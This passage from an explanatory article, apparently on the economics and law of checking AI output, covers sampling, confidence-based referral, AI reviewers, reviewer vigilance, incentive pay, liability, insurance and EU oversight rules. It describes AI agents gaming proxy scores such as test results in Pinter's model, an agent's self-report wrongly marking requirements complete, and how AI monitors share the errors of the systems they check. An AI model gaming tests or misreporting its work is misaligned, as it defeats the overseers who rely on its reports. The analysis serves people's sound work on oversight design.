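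The other 95 errors go out uncorrected. Sampling is also likely to miss rare disasters. If one of the 10,000 decisions is catastrophic, there is only a 5% chance that the sample includes it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes random audits of AI output as "cheap but shallow". A firm can improve its chances of catching serious errors by sampling high-stakes decisions more heavily, but it then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

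AI ratings can make a small sample of human ratings more informative. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design in which an AI rates every item and experts rate only some of them. The items with both ratings show how to correct the AI's ratings of the rest. The better the AI's ratings predict the experts', the fewer expert ratings the firm needs. The paper warns against dropping the experts just because the AI usually agrees with them, since agreement can vary a lot between types of item. For example, an AI that agrees with experts on 98% of routine insurance claims but only 60% of disputed ones would still have a high overall agreement rate if disputes were rare.

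### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Sampling measures how often a system makes errors, but a firm that wants to find them can refer the least certain cases to a person. Many AI models can attach a confidence score to an answer. The firm tests the system on cases with known answers, chooses a threshold and sends every case that scores below it to a reviewer. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions fall below the threshold and contain 60 of the 100 errors. Checking those 1,000 costs $4,000, and reviewers find errors six times as often as they would in a random sample. The other 40 errors go out unchecked.

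Referral depends on errors being more common where confidence is low. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two inexpensive AI models that grade text against a list of criteria, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and found this pattern for both on six of seven test sets with graded scales.

Other systems are often confident and wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) compared chatbots' answers on legal cases with the confidence they reported on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least nine in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. If a law firm's lawyers checked only the answers rated below nine, they would miss a wrong answer from Meta AI in nearly a third of all cases.

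A firm that relies on referral should know how many of the AI's confident answers are wrong, and what share of all its errors are confident ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both, using 90% confidence as the cutoff. It notes that a model can make few confident errors because it is rarely confident, in which case the firm has to refer almost everything.

Even accurate confidence scores leave some errors. In the example, 9,000 decisions go through without a check, and a confidence score of 99.6% would be accurate for them even though 40 are wrong. If an update makes the AI overconfident, it refers fewer cases and the system appears to have improved, so the firm also needs to check a random sample of the cases the AI did not refer.

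### Using a second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can review every case. It receives the task, the source material, the first AI's answer and instructions on what to look for. It then passes the answer, returns it for another attempt or refers it to a person. AI review is usually far cheaper than human review of the same items:

| Item | Human review | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Research proposal (Ding and colleagues) | $54.90 per proposal | $0.0046 per pair of proposals |
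| Video, up to one minute (Levi and colleagues) | $0.65 | $0.02 |
| Explanation of why an image persuades (*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*) | $0.60 for three people | $0.017 |

Ding and colleagues had an AI compare every pair of proposals for experiments at a research facility. Fifty proposals make 1,225 pairs, so ranking them costs about $5.60, compared with $2,745 for one human review of each. The AI's rankings were no worse than people's at identifying proposals that later led to publications, although neither identified them well.

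People screened the videos more accurately, with an F1 score of 0.98 compared with 0.91 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model priced in the table. At the reported rates, the model would miss about 39 of the 823 risky videos and wrongly flag about 117 safe ones, while people would miss about 25 and wrongly flag about 13. Human review costs $946 more and would avoid about 118 errors, so it is worth paying for if the average error costs the firm more than about $8. The comparison may favor people, because a senior colleague's judgment was the standard. Levi and colleagues also work for Zefr, a video-screening firm. Today's models are better than the ones they tested.

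On a narrower task, a current model's judgments were close to those of people. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* had GPT-6 Astra judge whether explanations were grounded in the image. People accepted 238 of the 247 explanations the model accepted. The model also rejected 33 that most human reviewers accepted, so using it as a filter would create some unnecessary work.

Work checked by an AI can cost more than twice as much as unchecked work. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having an AI check every step of a coding agent's work cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much in total as letting the agent work unchecked. In one part of Lijo's experiment, having a stronger Claude model check a weaker one's briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone, and no errors got through with either method.

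A more serious problem is that two AI systems may make the same mistakes. All six models that Levi and colleagues tested misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They did so more often when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

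Rao and Callison-Burch measured this overlap for the errors that referral misses. They checked how general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had graded the items that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. Those models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. Some of these errors may be differences in convention, since most of the AI graders were stricter than people on most of the graded scales. Even so, if a firm wants its own standards applied, a second AI would rarely flag the first one's departures from them.

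If the 96% figure applied to the 40 errors that got past referral in the earlier example, a second AI would catch only one or two of them, compared with about 20 if the two systems' errors were independent. Adding an AI reviewer to confidence-based referral may therefore help much less than the reviewer's overall accuracy suggests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's simulation, sending Jev's uncertain cases to another model saved money, but accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than with the best single model.

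Tests with planted errors can miss this problem. Lijo's AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, but Lijo had planted those errors, so they weren't mistakes that both models were prone to make. The result suggests that an AI reviewer should check a draft against the original records instead of judging whether it seems right. Using several different reviewers can also help. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* found that a group of AI verifiers greatly reduced missed errors in a controlled model, but the firm has to pay for every verifier on every case.

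Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers can create false confidence, because a larger share of work counts as verified while errors the AIs have in common still get through. Their model assumes a large penalty for this instead of estimating one. A firm can measure the problem in its own system by having people check a random sample of the cases that both AIs passed.

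## What reviewers catch when errors are rare

The $4 check paid for itself because reviewers caught 80% of errors. If they caught only 30%, the check would save $3 on average instead of $8, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate would rise from 0.5% to 1.3%.

A reviewer's detection rate tends to fall as the AI improves. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and reviewers, who now see fewer errors, catch 60% of them instead of 80%. A check then saves $3 on average, which is less than it costs. With only one of these changes, it would at least have broken even.

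### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines during the Second World War. In his best-known test, people watched a clock-like pointer and reported when it occasionally moved two steps at once. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive without making mistakes.

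*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a clock similar to Mackworth's, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such interruptions would add about 10% to what a firm spends on the reviewer's time.

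Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from background noise, grow more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or look away or daydream. These explanations are hard to distinguish using the results alone, because someone who isn't looking reports neither real signals nor false ones.

Mackworth's test most resembles live monitoring of an AI system, because in both, the signal soon passes. Someone who approves a loan or a payment has more time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, who can keep an image on the screen until they choose to move on. Radiologists still miss tumors, partly because tumors are rare.

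### Rare errors

In a simulated baggage-screening task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reduced the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the share of targets people missed rose fourfold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. Professional radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

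People in these experiments could distinguish targets from other items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a rare one. The effect was stronger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback of "correct, nothing there" teaches people not to expect a target. A firm that confirms each correct approval could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors.

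A reviewer can be right to want more evidence before flagging a decision. Suppose errors look, on average, 2.5 standard deviations more suspicious to her than correct decisions do, and both vary along a bell curve. A threshold that catches 80% of errors also flags 4.9% of correct decisions. If she raises the threshold until she catches only 30% of errors, she flags just 0.12% of correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, she misses 50 more errors and raises about 470 fewer false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a missed error does less than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. When the stakes are high, a missed error usually does far more harm than that, so wanting more evidence does the most damage in those cases.

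These experiments used letters, shapes and X-ray images, not loan files or computer code. Rare targets mostly appeared in 2–5% of trials, and few studies went below 1%, where many AI systems' error rates lie. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which may mean that researchers published striking results more readily. The direction of the effect is well established, but these experiments don't establish what share of errors a person reviewing AI output would catch.

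### Trust in the machine's answer

Someone checking an AI system starts from its answer, unlike a baggage screener, who has to find the target unaided. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the math ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one.

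Relying on a good AI is often sensible, so carelessness alone doesn't prove bias. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from a study of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and shows a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots. One participant noticed that the agent had taken prices from an unofficial website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

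That was in the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants ran several tasks at once, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them then found the right answer.

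The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text summary, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

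For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the checklist to the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with an ordinary display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when they spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
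| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgments came entirely from fewer false alarms. Of the quantities in the checking rule, the new display reduced the time per check by about 5% and left the detection rate at 54%. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant.

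The green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. They reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a check mark. Participants worked under unusually good conditions. They knew their job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one, and could search the web. Errors were also common, and a reviewer who sees one wrong answer in 100 would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

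### Paying a reviewer to stay alert

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying reviewers to be more attentive gets more expensive for a firm as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

The firm cannot see how carefully a reviewer works, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is right. Suppose a careful check takes effort she values at $4 and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she earns the bonus on 99% of decisions without checking any. Careful checking raises that to 99.8%. The gain of 0.8 percentage points is worth the effort to her only if the bonus is at least $500 per decision.

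| AI's error rate | What a careful check saves the firm | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $50 |
| 1% | $8 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $5,000 |

As the AI improves, the check saves less and the necessary bonus grows. If the firm could see a careful check and pay $4 for it directly, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.5%. When it can pay only for correct decisions, careful checking is worthwhile only at error rates above about 8%.

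Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on whether the final decisions are right, the necessary pay rises without limit as p approaches zero, even with elaborate bonus schemes. With simple bonuses, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes might slow that growth.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a firm may rationally delay adoption, rely on the AI alone, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The firm may do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look for errors.

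The proof by Yin and colleagues assumes that pay can't go below zero. A $500 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as much as a $500 bonus does, and would cost her only $1 per decision on average if she checked carefully. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $5,000, which few firms could collect from an employee. They could threaten to fire her instead, but that would motivate her no more than a fine equal to the value she puts on the job.

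Another option is to pay the reviewer for caught errors instead of correct decisions. A $500 reward for each real error she catches would cost the firm an average of $4 per decision. At an error rate of 0.1%, the reward could rise to $5,000 for the same average cost, but she would go about 1,250 decisions between rewards, so this suits people who don't mind irregular pay. The firm would also have to verify every error she reported.

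There is some evidence that rewards help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. Bastani and Cachon treat inattention as a choice that enough money can change. If some of it is involuntary, even the bonuses in the table may not achieve 80% detection.

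### Planted errors and second opinions

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors among the real cases and paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a $100 bonus makes a careful check worth $4 to the reviewer, no matter how good the AI is. This only works if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme in simulations that used formulas in place of human reviewers.

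Many countries already require airport screening machines to project images of fake weapons into real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the real displays. Planting additional targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

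But in another experiment with 160 students, planting only one of the two letters didn't help them detect the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often but didn't examine more of the display, which may explain the result. By analogy, planting wrong amounts in a stack of invoices might help reviewers notice wrong amounts but not a payment to the wrong company.

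Chen and Howe got a more discouraging result in a laboratory simulation of breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two people usually read each image and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe compared this practice with using a single first reader who also saw many planted tumors, keeping the total workload the same. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people probably found more tumors with the planted ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The readers had become more willing to report a tumor without getting better at recognizing one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

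Planted errors also take time to review. If they raised detection in the $4 example from 30% to 37.6%, the same increase as in Becker's 32-student experiment, a check would save $3.76 instead of $3. But that experiment added one planted display for every three real ones, and at that rate each real check would cost about $5.33 instead of $4. A firm could plant fewer errors, though in the 160-student experiment the benefit shrank when a letter appeared less often among the planted targets.

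Most other remedies have helped little. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the effect of rarity, including forcing a delay before answering, splitting the display into two parts, and showing people which areas they hadn't looked at. Adding a second human reader has had mixed results. Chen and Howe cite work by Wolfe and colleagues in which two people tended to miss the same targets, much as two AI systems can share errors.

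A reviewer could also reach her own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. This should help against automation bias, since Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (*When Thinking Pays Off*, 2025) note that people over-rely on AI advice even when their own judgment would have been better. Errors would be just as rare, though, and the review would take longer because she has to do the task herself. In the GDPval study, doing the task took almost four times as long as reviewing the AI's version. For a short task, such as deciding whether a photo shows a weapon, the difference could be negligible.

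### Sign-off as a way to assign blame

A check that catches few errors may survive because it determines who is responsible for the rest. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that when reviewers persistently get more work than they can handle, review becomes nominal but people remain accountable. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they don't really control. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices that after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

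Suppose the firm in the $4 example can pass $200 of each $1,000 loss to an outside contractor whose reviewer approved the decision. With 30% detection, reviewers miss seven errors in every 1,000 decisions, so passing on part of those losses saves the firm $1.40 per decision, in addition to the $3 from the errors they catch. The total of $4.40 makes the check worthwhile for the firm, although the contractor now pays $1.40 of it for harm the check didn't prevent.

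The firm would gain even more from a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading. Her review costs five cents and catches nothing, but the firm still passes on $200 for every error, or an average of $2 per decision. That leaves it $1.95 ahead per decision, compared with 40 cents for the real check. A contractor who understood the risk would charge more to take it on, but an individual employee who takes the blame for a bad decision usually has less power to demand higher pay.

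Poor detection also makes the AI look better than it is, because the firm's records contain only the errors that someone found. In 10,000 decisions with 100 errors, reviewers who catch 80% record an error rate of 0.8%, and reviewers who catch 30% record 0.3%. The second figure is below the original break-even rate of 0.5%, so if detection fell from 80% to 30%, the firm might wrongly conclude that the AI had improved and drop the checks.

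Firms can use planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, even if planting them doesn't improve detection. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that their detection rate for errors of that kind is between about 21% and 40%. Airport screeners must take remedial training if their monthly scores for detecting fake weapons fall below a set standard.

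## Who pays for errors and when the law requires a check

Even a reviewer who catches most errors may not be worth paying for if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an error in the $4 example causes $1,000 in total losses, but the firm bears only 10% of that, or $100. A check then saves the firm 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80, which is less than the $4 it costs, so the firm stops checking. The error rate at which checking breaks even has risen from 0.5% to 5%.

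Over 10,000 decisions, dropping the checks leaves the firm $32,000 better off and everyone else $72,000 worse off. Each check would have cost $4 and saved the firm and its victims a combined $8, but the firm will pay for checks only if it bears more than half of the loss.

### How harm ends up with other people

A firm usually pays for harm to an outsider only if the victim notices it, traces it to the firm and claims successfully. For example, if 50% of victims notice the harm, 40% of those claim successfully, and they recover 50% of their losses on average, the firm pays for 10% of the harm (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5).

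When a hiring system wrongly rejects someone, that person usually gets the same short email as every other rejected applicant and has no reason to suspect an error. Other victims know about the error but have no legal claim. A lender, for example, can often turn down a creditworthy applicant without breaking any law, as long as it doesn't discriminate. Even among people who do have a claim, hardly anyone hires a lawyer to recover $200.

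Contracts can also change who bears a loss. JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A large client can respond by demanding a lower price or by checking the agent's work itself, which it may do better than the provider because it knows what it wanted the agent to do. Consumers who click through the terms rarely negotiate the price or check the work.

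In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate two problems that economists had often treated as one. A "disappearing defendant" is never held liable for the harm, while a "judgment-proof" injurer is held liable but can't pay in full. The difference matters for high-stakes tasks. If only one victim in ten sues, the firm bears about 10% of the loss whether an error costs $1,000 or $100,000, so higher stakes still make checks more worthwhile. Victims probably also notice large losses more often than small ones, which would raise the firm's share as the stakes rise. Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by awarding ten times the damages to the one victim who sues, but only if the firm can pay.

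### Damages larger than the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes firms that don't have the money to pay for the harm they cause. It explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Its larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

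A firm can't lose more than its assets, so once a loss exceeds them, the firm's share of it halves each time the loss doubles. For example, suppose a firm has $5 million in assets and is legally liable for all the harm it does. Its AI makes two errors in every million decisions, and reviewers catch 80% of them. Checking a decision saves the firm $8 on average, whether an error does $5 million or $500 million of harm. In the $500 million case, the check saves the firm and its victims a combined $800 on average.

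Limited assets therefore make a firm indifferent to stakes above a certain level, but they don't by themselves make it check riskier tasks less. It may do so when riskier tasks also cost more to check. If the $500 million task needs a $12 expert and the $5 million task needs only a $4 reviewer, the firm will check the less dangerous task and leave the more dangerous one unchecked. This is most likely at startups and at subsidiaries that a parent company has set up with few assets. A firm that expects large future profits has more to lose than its current assets.

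Whether a firm checks for errors also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care under either rule, but injurers start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence, because proper care frees them from liability altogether. If a court accepts a $4 check as proper care, a firm under negligence owes nothing even for the 20% of errors its reviewers miss, so it will check if it has more than $400 to lose from an error. Under strict liability, it would need to have more than $500 to lose.

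That advantage depends on whether courts can recognize proper care. If a judge sees only a record that someone approved the decision, a click that costs the firm five cents protects it as well as a real review does.

Shavell (2005) considers a different remedy, requiring anyone who engages in a risky activity to hold a minimum level of assets. This raises the most an injurer can lose, but it can also shut out small firms that would have operated safely.

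### Whether firms spend too little on verification

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms have a reason to deploy unverified AI because they keep the gains while the risk spreads to everyone else. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reaches a less clear-cut answer in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The paper is a theoretical model of an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents.

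Each agent in the model values the firm's profit, but it also values a proxy score, such as test results, which can improve even if the agent doesn't deliver the software the firm wanted. The agent diverts some of its capacity to raising that score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. No single firm is large enough to affect that probability noticeably, so each ignores its own contribution.

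Owners can pay for verification that makes the proxy score harder to earn, for example by testing software with hidden tests. When Pinter holds AI capacity fixed, owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though a lower common risk benefits everyone. If all firms verify more, useful production expands, firms compete for a fixed number of workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the fall in diversion, so the verification achieves less than each owner expected. Without the common risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. The gain from lowering that risk may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

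Pinter has a firmer result on how firms divide their spending between AI capacity and verification. If all firms moved a little money from capacity to verification, agents would divert less, the common risk would fall, and people would be better off. Useful output wouldn't fall, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity.

These results assume identical small firms, a fixed supply of labor, and a common loss that reduces profits but leaves the agents' proxy scores intact. They also cover only small changes from what firms would choose on their own. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible input values. Under their central estimates, the chance of a common loss in a year is 0.1% to 1.3%, and the feedback from that risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. But these inputs are guesses, and two of the 36 scenarios the models also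 supplied imply probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

The model includes no one like the victims in the $4 example. Nobody in it wrongly loses a loan or gets hit by a robot, so it isn't evidence that firms check such decisions enough. The verification it describes is also closer to automated testing than to a person reading each output. Still, it suggests that the effect of one firm checking more can be a poor guide to the effect of all firms doing so.

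### Liability for defective AI

Firms bear more of the loss from errors when liability law helps more victims win compensation. The main change in Europe is the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The revision brings AI and other software into scope and covers psychological harm (Inside Privacy, 2026). Courts may presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

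EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The delays matter because a victim generally can't invoke a directive against a private company until the country has written it into national law.

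The new rules cover products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that an official correction moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new rules. Since AI companies update their systems often, the new rules could soon cover many existing ones.

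The directive raises the firm's share of the loss much more for some errors than for others. ActuIA points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A person injured by a defective robot can therefore claim compensation, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a defective scoring system probably can't. The manufacturer is also often not the company that decides how many of the system's actions to check. A hospital or warehouse that only uses a defective system may bear no more of the loss than before.

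Even if victims became much more likely to win claims, a firm might not restore a check. If the directive doubled the share of aware victims who win a claim, from two-fifths to four-fifths, the firm in the $4 example would bear 20% of the loss instead of 10%. A check would then save it $1.60, still well below the check's $4 cost.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by someone's fault in building or using AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.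 But the AI Act mostly sets requirements for companies and lets regulators fine them. It doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, so it does little to raise the share of the loss that a firm pays.

### Insurance and reputation

Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but its effect on checking depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell notes that insurers can easily link premiums to a safety device that is cheap to verify. But if they can't tell how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators, full insurance reduces the utility's reason to train them. Similarly, an insurer can confirm that a firm's software holds all payments for approval, but it can't easily tell whether the approver reads them.

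Firms with few assets also have less reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 fully insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses the victim would otherwise have borne.

Until recently, many ordinary business insurance policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI" coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains why insurers are now uneasy about this. One badly calibrated AI camera on a production line can pass an entire defective batch before anyone notices, producing thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

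In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, up from zero a year earlier, with 2,369 already in force. These records are insurers' filings with state regulators, so they show that insurers may use the exclusions but not how many customers have one. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) cautions that actual use may stay unclear until policies come up for renewal.

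An insurance exclusion for AI errors can encourage checks but leave victims with less compensation. Suppose a contractor with $200,000 in assets relies on an AI-generated design, and an error in it does $1 million of harm. If insurance covers the loss, the victim gets the full $1 million, and the contractor pays little beyond its premiums. With an exclusion, the contractor loses its $200,000 and the victim never recovers the other $800,000. The contractor then has more reason to check the next design. But if the insurer had required careful checks as a condition of cover, the exclusion would also remove that requirement.

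While some insurers are pulling back from covering AI, Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are explicitly adding AI cover to their policies. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to go further and sell AI work with a guaranteed outcome, which would move the loss from the customer to the seller. A seller that promised to pay for every error, and had the money to do so, would have reason to make every check that costs less than the errors it would prevent.

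A public error can damage a firm's reputation even if no one sues. If the firm loses customers as a result, it can lose more than the victim did, which would put its share of the loss above 100%. This gives companies a strong reason to prevent errors that make headlines, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. Concern for reputation protects rejected job applicants much less, because they don't know about the error and usually aren't customers.

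### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some laws require human oversight even if it costs the firm more than it saves. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

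The law treats systems as high-risk if they serve certain purposes in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

It also covers AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as a safety component in a lift. A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from the rules if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

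The list classifies systems by their use rather than by how much loss one error could cause. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk even if it only handles $500 loans. A coding agent that could delete a company's entire customer database generally isn't, because writing software is not on the list. Handling car insurance claims isn't on the list either, so the insurer described earlier, with 14,400 claims a day and one reviewer, could fall outside Article 14.

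For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't specify what share of decisions a person must see or how long a review should take. The two-person rule for remote biometric identification is much more specific, but it has an exception for policing and border control where the law treats the rule as disproportionate.

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the eight areas, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for those areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help companies comply weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The postponement did not change the oversight duties, according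 to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

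A firm can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a person take part in every significant decision before it takes effect, so that the decision is not solely automated. Or it can automate the decision under an exception and offer human review to those who ask for it. The second way is usually much cheaper.

The definition of human involvement matters more when a firm saves more by automating. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

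In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts, had argued that the banks made the decisions. But a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A bank employee who nearly always follows the score may therefore not be enough to keep the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

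Courts can disagree about whether the same review process involves humans enough. Uber deactivated drivers whom its software had flagged for possible fraud, and said that employees had examined the cases. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human involvement, but in 2023 the city's appeal court found that the employees' role in the contested deactivations was little more than symbolic.

The two laws therefore ask for quite different amounts of oversight:

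| Rule | Coverage | Depth | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | No fixed share | Competent, trained overseers with authority, but no minimum time | While the system is in use |
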